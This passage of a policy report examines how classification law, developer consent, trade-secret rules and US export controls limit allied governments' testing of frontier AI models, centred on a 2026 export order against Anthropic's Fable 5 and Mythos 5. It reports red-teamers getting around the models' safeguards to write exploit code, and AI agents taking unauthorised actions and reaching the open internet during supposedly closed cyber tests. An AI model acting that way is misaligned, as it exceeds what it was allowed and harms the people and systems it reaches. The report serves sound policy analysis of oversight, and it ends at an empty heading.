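The reason is the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is classified as soon as it exists, without the decision by an official that most other secrets require.

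This doctrine creates a problem for anyone who tests an AI model, because the government could argue that a chatbot's correct description of a secret warhead detail was Restricted Data, even though no official had written it. The courts have never settled how far the doctrine applies to private people, and a model's output would be a harder case still. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

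Grading the answers is sensitive too. The Energy Department tells people with clearances not to confirm or deny the accuracy of classified nuclear information that appears in public. A grader who tells a developer that the chatbot got question 12 right has confirmed the information in the answer. The score can therefore be more sensitive than the conversation, and an ally who has the conversation may still be refused the score.

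The Atomic Energy Act bars the government from sharing Restricted Data with another country except under agreements it allows. The president has to approve such an agreement, and Congress has time to review and possibly block it. The NSA could take just an afternoon to add Canada to the list of countries allowed to see its cyber report, but nobody could add a country that quickly for a weapon design.

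Britain has the broadest agreement, the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement. Congress had amended the Atomic Energy Act that year to allow exchanges about weapon design with countries that, like Britain, had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The agreement lets the two governments exchange classified information for defence planning, training, and assessing what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons. It also covers military reactors and, where the sender decides it is necessary, information that would improve the other's weapon design. Neither may pass the other's information to a third country without authorisation. The two governments used to renew parts of the agreement every ten years, but in 2024 they made those parts indefinite.

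The agreement probably allows some sharing of AI test results, though it was written with hostile states and warheads in mind. A test of whether a chatbot could help an enemy design a bomb resembles an assessment of what potential enemies could do. A test involving a terrorist group fits the agreement less well. The Energy Department also puts information on improvised nuclear devices in a restricted category called Sigma 20, so even an American with a Q clearance needs further approval to see it. Questions about what a terrorist could build with a chatbot's help might well fall into that category.

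The other three partners have less access to American nuclear information. Canada and Australia signed agreements with the United States in the 1950s that cover matters such as defence planning and training but do not allow the exchange on weapon design that Britain has. Australia's newer agreement with Britain and the United States, for its planned nuclear-powered submarines, covers naval reactors. New Zealand appears to have no comparable agreement. A Five Eyes working group on nuclear risks from AI could therefore discuss public information together, but only its British and American members could normally discuss classified weapon design.

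The best-known government test of a commercial model for nuclear risk shows how little information leaves a classified test. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models, partly in a Top Secret environment. Its experts could compare a model's answers with real weapons knowledge. Anthropic received a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, in a form its staff could use. The company used the list to build an automated filter, which it reported in August 2025 was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

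That percentage is public, but the classified questions and detailed results are not. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said that a British reviewer saw them. UK AISI could test the filter from outside by sending it suspicious prompts, but without weapons knowledge it could not tell which wrong answers were dangerously close to right. The British experts with that knowledge work mainly at AWE, which builds the country's warheads for the Ministry of Defence. They are the allied reviewers most likely to be allowed to read the American results, but they would need to confirm that the 1958 arrangements let them discuss those results with UK AISI.

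## What controls access to evidence that is not classified?

The developer decides who sees unclassified evidence, and no foreign disclosure officer has to approve its release. But the US government can add conditions under export control law, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners everywhere from two Anthropic models, whatever clearances they held.

### The developer's consent

CAISI and UK AISI can test unreleased models because developers have agreed to let them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Three more agreements in May 2026 brought the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The 2024 agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, and the 2026 ones added testing in classified environments.

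In a classified environment, government experts can test a model with secret questions without taking the questions to a company's offices. A British evaluator would probably need the developer's agreement as well as the American government's to attend such a test.

UK AISI's agreements also give it access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That access can go well beyond questioning a model. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

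The institute's lack of regulatory power came up in a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026. A peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not offer the power, according to Hansard's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even with that power, the institute might struggle to examine a model that an American company had never offered in Britain.

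### Confidentiality, evaluators and onward sharing

Neither institute appears to have published its full testing agreements, so outsiders have to infer the terms from announcements and company behavior. The agreements almost certainly include confidentiality clauses. Executive Order 14409 promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure protections, and a company would probably not accept weaker terms when sharing a model that has no safeguards. The institutes publish some findings, so the agreements must allow publication, perhaps after the developer has checked a draft for secrets.

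It is not publicly known whether a developer can reject an individual evaluator, such as one who used to work for a competitor, but developers do choose between organisations. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos, called Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic has not published its criteria for who keeps access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the industry's access standards as fragmented and ad hoc.

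A company can withhold a new model from an institute that has tested its earlier ones. On 1 September 2026, two months after the June export order ended, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first letting UK AISI test it, although American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release, and that Anthropic's reasons were unconfirmed. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, so the same evaluators, with the same clearances, could examine one company's best model but not another's. The White House did not ask for new models to be held back from British testers until later that month.

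UK AISI and CAISI can share findings most easily when a developer has agreed to work with both of them. They have worked together on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and each company could allow the two teams to discuss the same material. It is less clear what they can share if a developer has an agreement only with CAISI. A CAISI evaluator could probably tell UK AISI that a model had failed a test, since that is the US government's own observation. But she would need the developer's permission to explain the failure by describing how its filter works, because that is the company's information.

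### Secrecy rules for officials who see company secrets

A clearance does not entitle an evaluator to a developer's secrets, because the developer had no part in the decision to grant it. If a developer shares its secrets, other laws limit what officials can do with them, whether or not those officials hold a clearance.

| Law | Whom it binds | Effect on a developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | US federal employees | They commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets learned at work without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of the job. |
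| US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | US agencies | Agencies may refuse public requests for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. |
| English law on breach of confidence | Anyone who receives information in confidence | The developer can sue. |
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | UK public bodies | They may refuse public requests for information that a company gave them in confidence. Trade secrets have a separate exemption, which officials must weigh against the public interest. |
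| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Mainly officials and government contractors | They commit a crime if they make damaging disclosures in certain categories, which include defence and information likely to help someone commit a crime. |
| UK National Security Act 2023 | Anyone | A person commits a crime by disclosing a trade secret without authority on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one. |

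An employee of the American institute who emails the design of OpenAI's safety filter to a friend at UK AISI may be committing a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, even though the design is unclassified and the friend has DV clearance. The transfer would ordinarily be lawful if OpenAI had agreed to it.

British law has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. The Official Secrets Act might cover a method for getting around a model's safeguards, because criminals could use the method, but it would probably not cover a developer's training budget. The National Security Act does not exempt disclosures to friendly governments, so a British official who secretly gave a developer's design to an American agency could also be breaking the law.

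These differences give developers good reason to be cautious. The Trade Secrets Act covers American officials but not British officials who receive a document from them. Once a secret reached London, the developer would have to rely on British law and on whatever the institute had promised. A careful company might therefore want a separate agreement with the British government, even if Britain had thoroughly vetted the evaluator.

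### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

US export controls can apply to conversations and documents that never leave the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out this "deemed export" rule, which does not cover disclosures to US citizens or permanent residents.

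The Commerce Department, which runs export controls on civilian technology, mainly considers what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. A security clearance has little effect. Sharing technology with a British engineer normally counts as an export to the United Kingdom, whether the engineer has Developed Vetting (DV) or no vetting at all.

Ordinary US export rules place few restrictions on close allies. Exports to Canada have long needed few licences, and in April 2024 the Commerce Department removed most of the remaining requirements for Britain and Australia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. All the Five Eyes partners were on the rule's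 list of favoured countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

The department can also impose a licence requirement without changing its general rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends a single company a confidential letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it can take effect immediately. In August 2022 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Almost four years later it sent one restricting access to AI models, including access by allies.

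### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, but has stronger safeguards. Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

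Amazon researchers then found a way around those safeguards that let them use Fable 5 to look for software flaws and write code to exploit them (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

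On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

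The letter restricted access by both place and person. A British evaluator visiting California needed a licence because she was a foreign person. Xander Davies, the American who leads UK AISI's work on breaking safeguards, would have needed one in London because the model would have left the United States. Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States also lost access.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, that evening. The company called the order disproportionate but said it would obey. It said the researchers had asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that publicly available models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

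The peer's claim that UK AISI had found weaknesses before the launch could still be true, since a narrow method can work on some requests without being universal. The dispute was about how much a narrow method mattered. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled a model for every such method, developers could hardly release anything. The government seems to have been more worried about what a hacker could do with the model after getting around the safeguards. Amazon's method reportedly produced working attacks, which makes that worry easier to understand. But the order went much further than requiring a fix for that method.

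Company staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the government loosened the order in two steps.

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Position of an allied government's evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Anthropic needed a licence to give her either model |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for everyone | Open to approved US organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
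| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Open to approved organisations, at first American ones | She could use Fable 5 like anyone else, but still needed Anthropic's agreement for Mythos 5 |

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, after what he called "significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a British employee of Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

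Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it released current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of either model. BIS had also reassessed the risk that the models would reach people the government wanted to keep them from. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's method in most cases, and warned that it might also block harmless requests more often.

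The settlement gave the US government information that its allies may lack. Anthropic promised it expanded early access to models that could affect national security, along with reports on jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The published commitments do not require the company to share the same information with the British or Australian governments. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can still pull back access at its discretion.

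### Exemptions for allies and cleared foreigners

Allied governments had no exemption from the order in June. Axios reported on the first day that it covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. The published passages of the letter do not exempt allies or people with clearances, and the British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. An anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The US government later lifted the order for everyone at once, without a separate exemption for Britain, which is consistent with the source's account.

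Foreign nationals who regained access on 26 June did so because of their employer, and holding a clearance made no difference. An uncleared British technician at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, while a UK AISI evaluator with DV clearance could not. The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which argued that restricting allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

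What happened to UK AISI is less clear. The order's wording covered it, and the institute presumably lost access with everyone else once Anthropic switched off the models. On 16 June the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with the US government. She did not say that the institute had kept any special access.

UK AISI may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and Dragos, two American companies that use it to defend computer systems, told Bloomberg that they still had it while the order was in effect. Anthropic told ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that the agency would no longer get the Mythos access it had expected. We cannot infer from either case what happened in London, because the institute already had an established relationship with Anthropic.

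The institute probably regained access to Mythos 5 during the summer. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it reported on cyber tests in which it had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The institute could have run those tests before 12 June, so the timing of its report suggests renewed access but does not prove it.

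The order had already damaged confidence among Britain's counterparts. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). In August, five US senators asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting access for allied users and for foreign employees who pose no security risk (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026).

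The decision process also left little room for objections on behalf of allies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State and Defense Departments, which manage most US alliances, normally help review export licence applications. They may have advised informally on this order, but the procedure did not guarantee them a say.

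### Is using a model an export?

Critics doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation about technology that could help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), there is no precedent for requiring a licence on those grounds for all foreigners worldwide.

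The deemed export rule also may not cover the use of Fable 5. It applies when a company releases technology or source code, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the model's code or weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

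The government's best answer may be that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the responses. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the export rules already face a similar problem with ordinary programs. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

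The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules. Even if they are right, some of the evidence a reviewer needs could still require a licence.

| What the evaluator receives | Would it count as an export? |
|---|---|
| Answers to her prompts | Doubtful; Commerce treated access as an export in June, against its earlier advice on cloud software |
| The model's weights | Probably, because they are the technology itself |
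| Source code for a safeguard | Probably, if the code is under control |
| Published research about the model | Normally not |

Most allied testing involves prompts, so the dispute over how the rules apply to them matters most often. The rules are clearest for model weights, which a developer would be least likely to share anyway.

A customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal a week later gave the court much less reason to decide the question. A favourable ruling would also have come too late for most evaluators. A company facing criminal penalties will obey the letter before contesting it, as Anthropic did, and a 30-day testing window could close before a judge had considered the case.

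### The arms export rule that counts a foreign clearance

American arms export rules give weight to an ally's vetting in one situation, which concerns a foreign company's employees who hold another nationality. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons and technical data about them. Even if a British company had permission to receive American missile drawings, showing them to such an employee could once count as a transfer to another country. The company might need separate American approval for the employee, and asking staff about their origins risked breaking British discrimination law.

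The State Department changed the rule in August 2011, the same month as its letter to the British Embassy. Section 126.18 allows an approved foreign company or government body to share unclassified defence items with regular employees who are dual nationals or citizens of a third country, without seeking US approval for each employee. The employer must have procedures to keep the items from reaching unauthorised people. It can either rely on security clearances granted by its own government, or screen employees for close ties to countries under American arms restrictions and have them sign nondisclosure agreements.

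In its letter to the embassy, the U.S. Department of State accepted BPSS under the screening option. A British employee with SC or DV could qualify through the clearance option instead. Both governments also recognised that an investigation into diverted items might require them to exchange employees' personal information, which they would keep within government channels.

Meera, the Indian citizen with SC in the invented Virginia test, would benefit from this rule if she worked for an approved British defence company. Her employer could show her unclassified American technical data in Britain based on her British clearance, and India would not need to vouch for her. For a classified document, the 1961 agreement would apply again, and the United States would decide whether to release the document to someone of her nationality.

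A 2024 change for AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, also relies on clearances. It lets approved British and Australian organisations share unclassified defence items with certain dual nationals who hold a clearance equivalent to SECRET or above.

ITAR does not normally apply to commercial AI models such as Fable 5, which the government treated as a Commerce Department matter, but it could apply to a model that a contractor built specifically for a weapon. The Commerce rules contain a similar provision, section 734.20 of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets an organisation abroad that may lawfully hold American technology share it with a regular employee from a third country without another licence, if the organisation meets certain conditions. A clearance from the host government can satisfy one of those conditions.

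Under both sets of rules, an employee's clearance helps only after the United States has allowed the organisation to receive the item. In June 2026 Anthropic could not give either model to UK AISI without a licence, so no rule about the institute's staff could have restored their access.

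## What has happened when allies tried to review the same models?

In June 2026, UK AISI lacked the export licence it needed for access. In nearly every other attempt at shared review since 2024, access has depended on the developer's consent, although by September 2026 the White House was trying to influence that consent. The main announcements and news reports on these events do not mention security clearances as a condition of access or a reason for refusing it. The institutes may have checked clearances in private, but no official has publicly cited them as the reason an ally was kept out.

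| Date | Event | Who had access | Permission at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Both institutes, before release | Developer's consent, which both companies gave |
| 2025 | Work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards | Both institutes | Developer's consent, which both companies gave |
| June 2026 | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At first nobody, then approved American organisations | Export authorisation |
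| July 2026 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model | Probably anyone who downloaded it | Probably none |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, before release | Developer's consent, which OpenAI gave |
| September 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | Approved American organisations | Developer's consent, which Anthropic withheld from UK AISI |
| October 2026 | Britain announces tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon | UK AISI, and cyber security experts whom Google had vetted | Developer's consent, after talks with the US government |

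### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

The American and British AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. They planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and agreed to look into exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. A public model was an easy place to start because the testers needed nobody's permission to use it. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gave a more ambitious summary in *Updates on AISI's work* that included sharing access to models.

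The developers had to agree before the institutes could do that. When the American institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, NIST said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners" at the British institute. The companies therefore knew from the start that British evaluators would be involved, which probably made it easier for the two teams to discuss what they found.

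The institutes then ran two joint tests before the end of the year, evaluating each model before its release. They reported on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on o1 in December. These are still the clearest public examples of two allied governments reviewing the same unreleased model. Since the institutes published both reports, the tests probably relied on little or no classified material. If so, nobody had to recognise a clearance or make a release decision.

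According to the AI Security Institute, the 2025 work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards was meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose gives a company a good reason to consent, because a skilled team attacks its safeguards before criminals do. However, the company also has to let foreign officials see where those safeguards are weak.

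In July 2025, a wider group of countries ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Its stated aim was to improve testing methods, which countries can do without sharing anything secret about a particular model.

### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, told reporters that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from this work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Those countries could read the published findings but could not repeat the tests, because Anthropic had not given them the model.

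Britain still had privileged access when Anthropic launched its next models in June. In the Lords debate that month, the minister said that few organisations besides UK AISI had been able to use the two models ahead of their release, according to Hansard.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models. Moonshot had apparently published Kimi K3's weights, since UK AISI's summary contrasts it with "closed weight" American models and industry comparisons in September listed it among the leading open-weight models.

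If the weights were public in July, the institutes could download the model without permission, as with GLM-5.2, and so could Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The institutes needed developers' consent only to access the closed American models in the comparison. The assessment is therefore good evidence that the two teams could still work together in July 2026, but weak evidence that they would share what they knew about an unreleased American model.

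An ally that can test only open-weight models might also learn about a new hacking ability several months after it first appears in a closed model. In a separate study published that summer, UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

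### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

About a week after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not been able to test the model before its release. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

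The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes what appears to be the same letter, in which the institute said Anthropic had "made clear" at the release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. On that account, Anthropic had limited access to American organisations rather than singling out UK AISI, much as the Commerce Department had in late June when it approved a list of American organisations for Mythos 5.

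De Zoete also stressed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and that its relationships with developers still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. "A range" is accurate but careful wording, since it does not mean that the institute sees every important model.

Mint does not name the committee, but it may have been the Commons Business and Trade Committee, whose chair had already written to de Zoete that month. In that letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and asked for a reply by 15 September. He did not mention Mythos 5.1.

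Anthropic released a companion model, Fable 5.1, on the same day. If it differs from Mythos 5.1 only in its safeguards, as Fable 5 did from Mythos 5, British evaluators could have learned some, but not all, of what they wanted to know by testing it.

In Britain, Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model in the House of Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

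ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also a version behind. It began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

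It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) both present it as the cause. But Politico's story appeared more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, and the accounts do not give the date the office contacted Anthropic. The company may have received the request before 1 September. It may also have held the model back before the wider request came, either for its own reasons or after an informal conversation.

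The accounts also differ on how forceful the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies, while Bloomberg's reports used "told" and Butcher used "ordered". No published document shows a legal order like the Commerce Department's letter in June, so "asked" is probably the safest description. Formally, the missing permission was therefore Anthropic's consent.

Anthropic had strong reasons to treat a request as more than a suggestion, given the June export order and the promises it had made when the government lifted it. It could refuse, but it had to consider what the government might do next. OpenAI had published no such promises, and its response is not known. It declined to comment to Bloomberg.

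### The reasons each side gave

An unnamed senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model and added that the developers were "American companies".

The security argument has some merit. A model that finds software flaws can find them in American power stations and banks, whose operators need time to repair them. But this is a better reason to delay a release to thousands of customers than to keep a model from one government institute, whose staff test models to report such flaws.

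Testing does carry risks, however. During UK AISI's own cyber tests, AI agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, and the institute later published an account of how it had tightened its security. No official cited the incident as a reason for the request. It would also be a weak reason to treat British testers differently from American ones, since Anthropic, a US company, had just reviewed four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

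UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which makes it harder to accept the claim that the policy covered every new frontier model. The claim could still be true if the US government had finished its own review of Astra before OpenAI gave the model to the British. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the White House had not applied it consistently.

Anthropic gave less explanation. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It gave UK AISI no reason, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a Bloomberg report. But the announcement suggests that Anthropic saw the restriction as temporary and thought the government had a say in when it ended.

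The British Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle the risks of AI alone. In private, British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

Outside observers disagreed about what the episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. Washington could then see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the US government was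 delaying access for the better-equipped tester.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but no American official is reported to have given that reason.

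### What Britain regained in October

On Sunday 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech at Imperial College London, which the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said UK AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He also described weeks of work with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release.

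The minister, Narayan, said "retain", but the headlines described a restoration. The Indian Express noted that British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. By saying "retain", Narayan could announce good news without admitting to a loss.

| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, in his speech | Confirmed by the British government |
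| Britain negotiated with the US government and developers over access | Narayan, in his speech | Confirmed by the British government |
| The White House had asked two companies to hold models back | Politico's anonymous sources, then an unnamed British official | Reported, with unofficial confirmation |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph, followed by Bloomberg and others | Reported; the main accounts quote no American official |
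| Access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The Telegraph, as Butcher relays it | Reported |
| Narayan's lobbying changed the policy | The Telegraph | Reported; Narayan credited talks at several meetings |
| UK AISI has received Mythos 5.1 | Nobody in these accounts | Unknown |

Gemini 4 Argon is a weak test of whether the request still stood, because Google makes the model and the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Google had already announced the model and planned to limit it to a vetted group of cyber security experts. The institute was therefore testing it before wide release, but the speech does not show that British evaluators received it before everyone else. A better test would be whether Anthropic gives UK AISI its next Mythos model before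 launch.

Narayan credited a meeting of leading AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the UN General Assembly in New York. Burnham had met Trump there two days before Politico's story appeared. Ministers and company executives seem to have settled the dispute. The accounts do not describe any role for the 2024 agreement between the two institutes, although it had promised shared access to models.

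Reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That warning is probably useful to anyone planning a test, because the British government had an understanding with Washington, but nobody has published terms that would stop Washington from changing its mind.

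### Parliament and the November letter

The Commons committee finally questioned the institute on 13 October, the day after the speech. MPs also asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they worked with UK AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The return of access did not reassure the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute but concludes that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the British framework. The committee also recognised that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.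 Britain would find this gap hard to close alone, because its laws would reach those companies mainly through their business in Britain.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that, though they were highly uncertain, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the letter on 30 November and said he wanted an agreement on AI when Britain hosted the G20 summit in 2027.

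News reports of his evidence do not mention a new dispute over access, but they show why access matters more to Britain than it did in 2024. The Prime Minister was now basing his foreign policy partly on the institute's judgment of frontier models, and the institute can judge only the models it can examine. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) pointed out that Trump had rejected the need for such guardrails in September. Britain hoped to persuade his government, which could also limit the evidence Britain used to do so.

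### Australia and Canada

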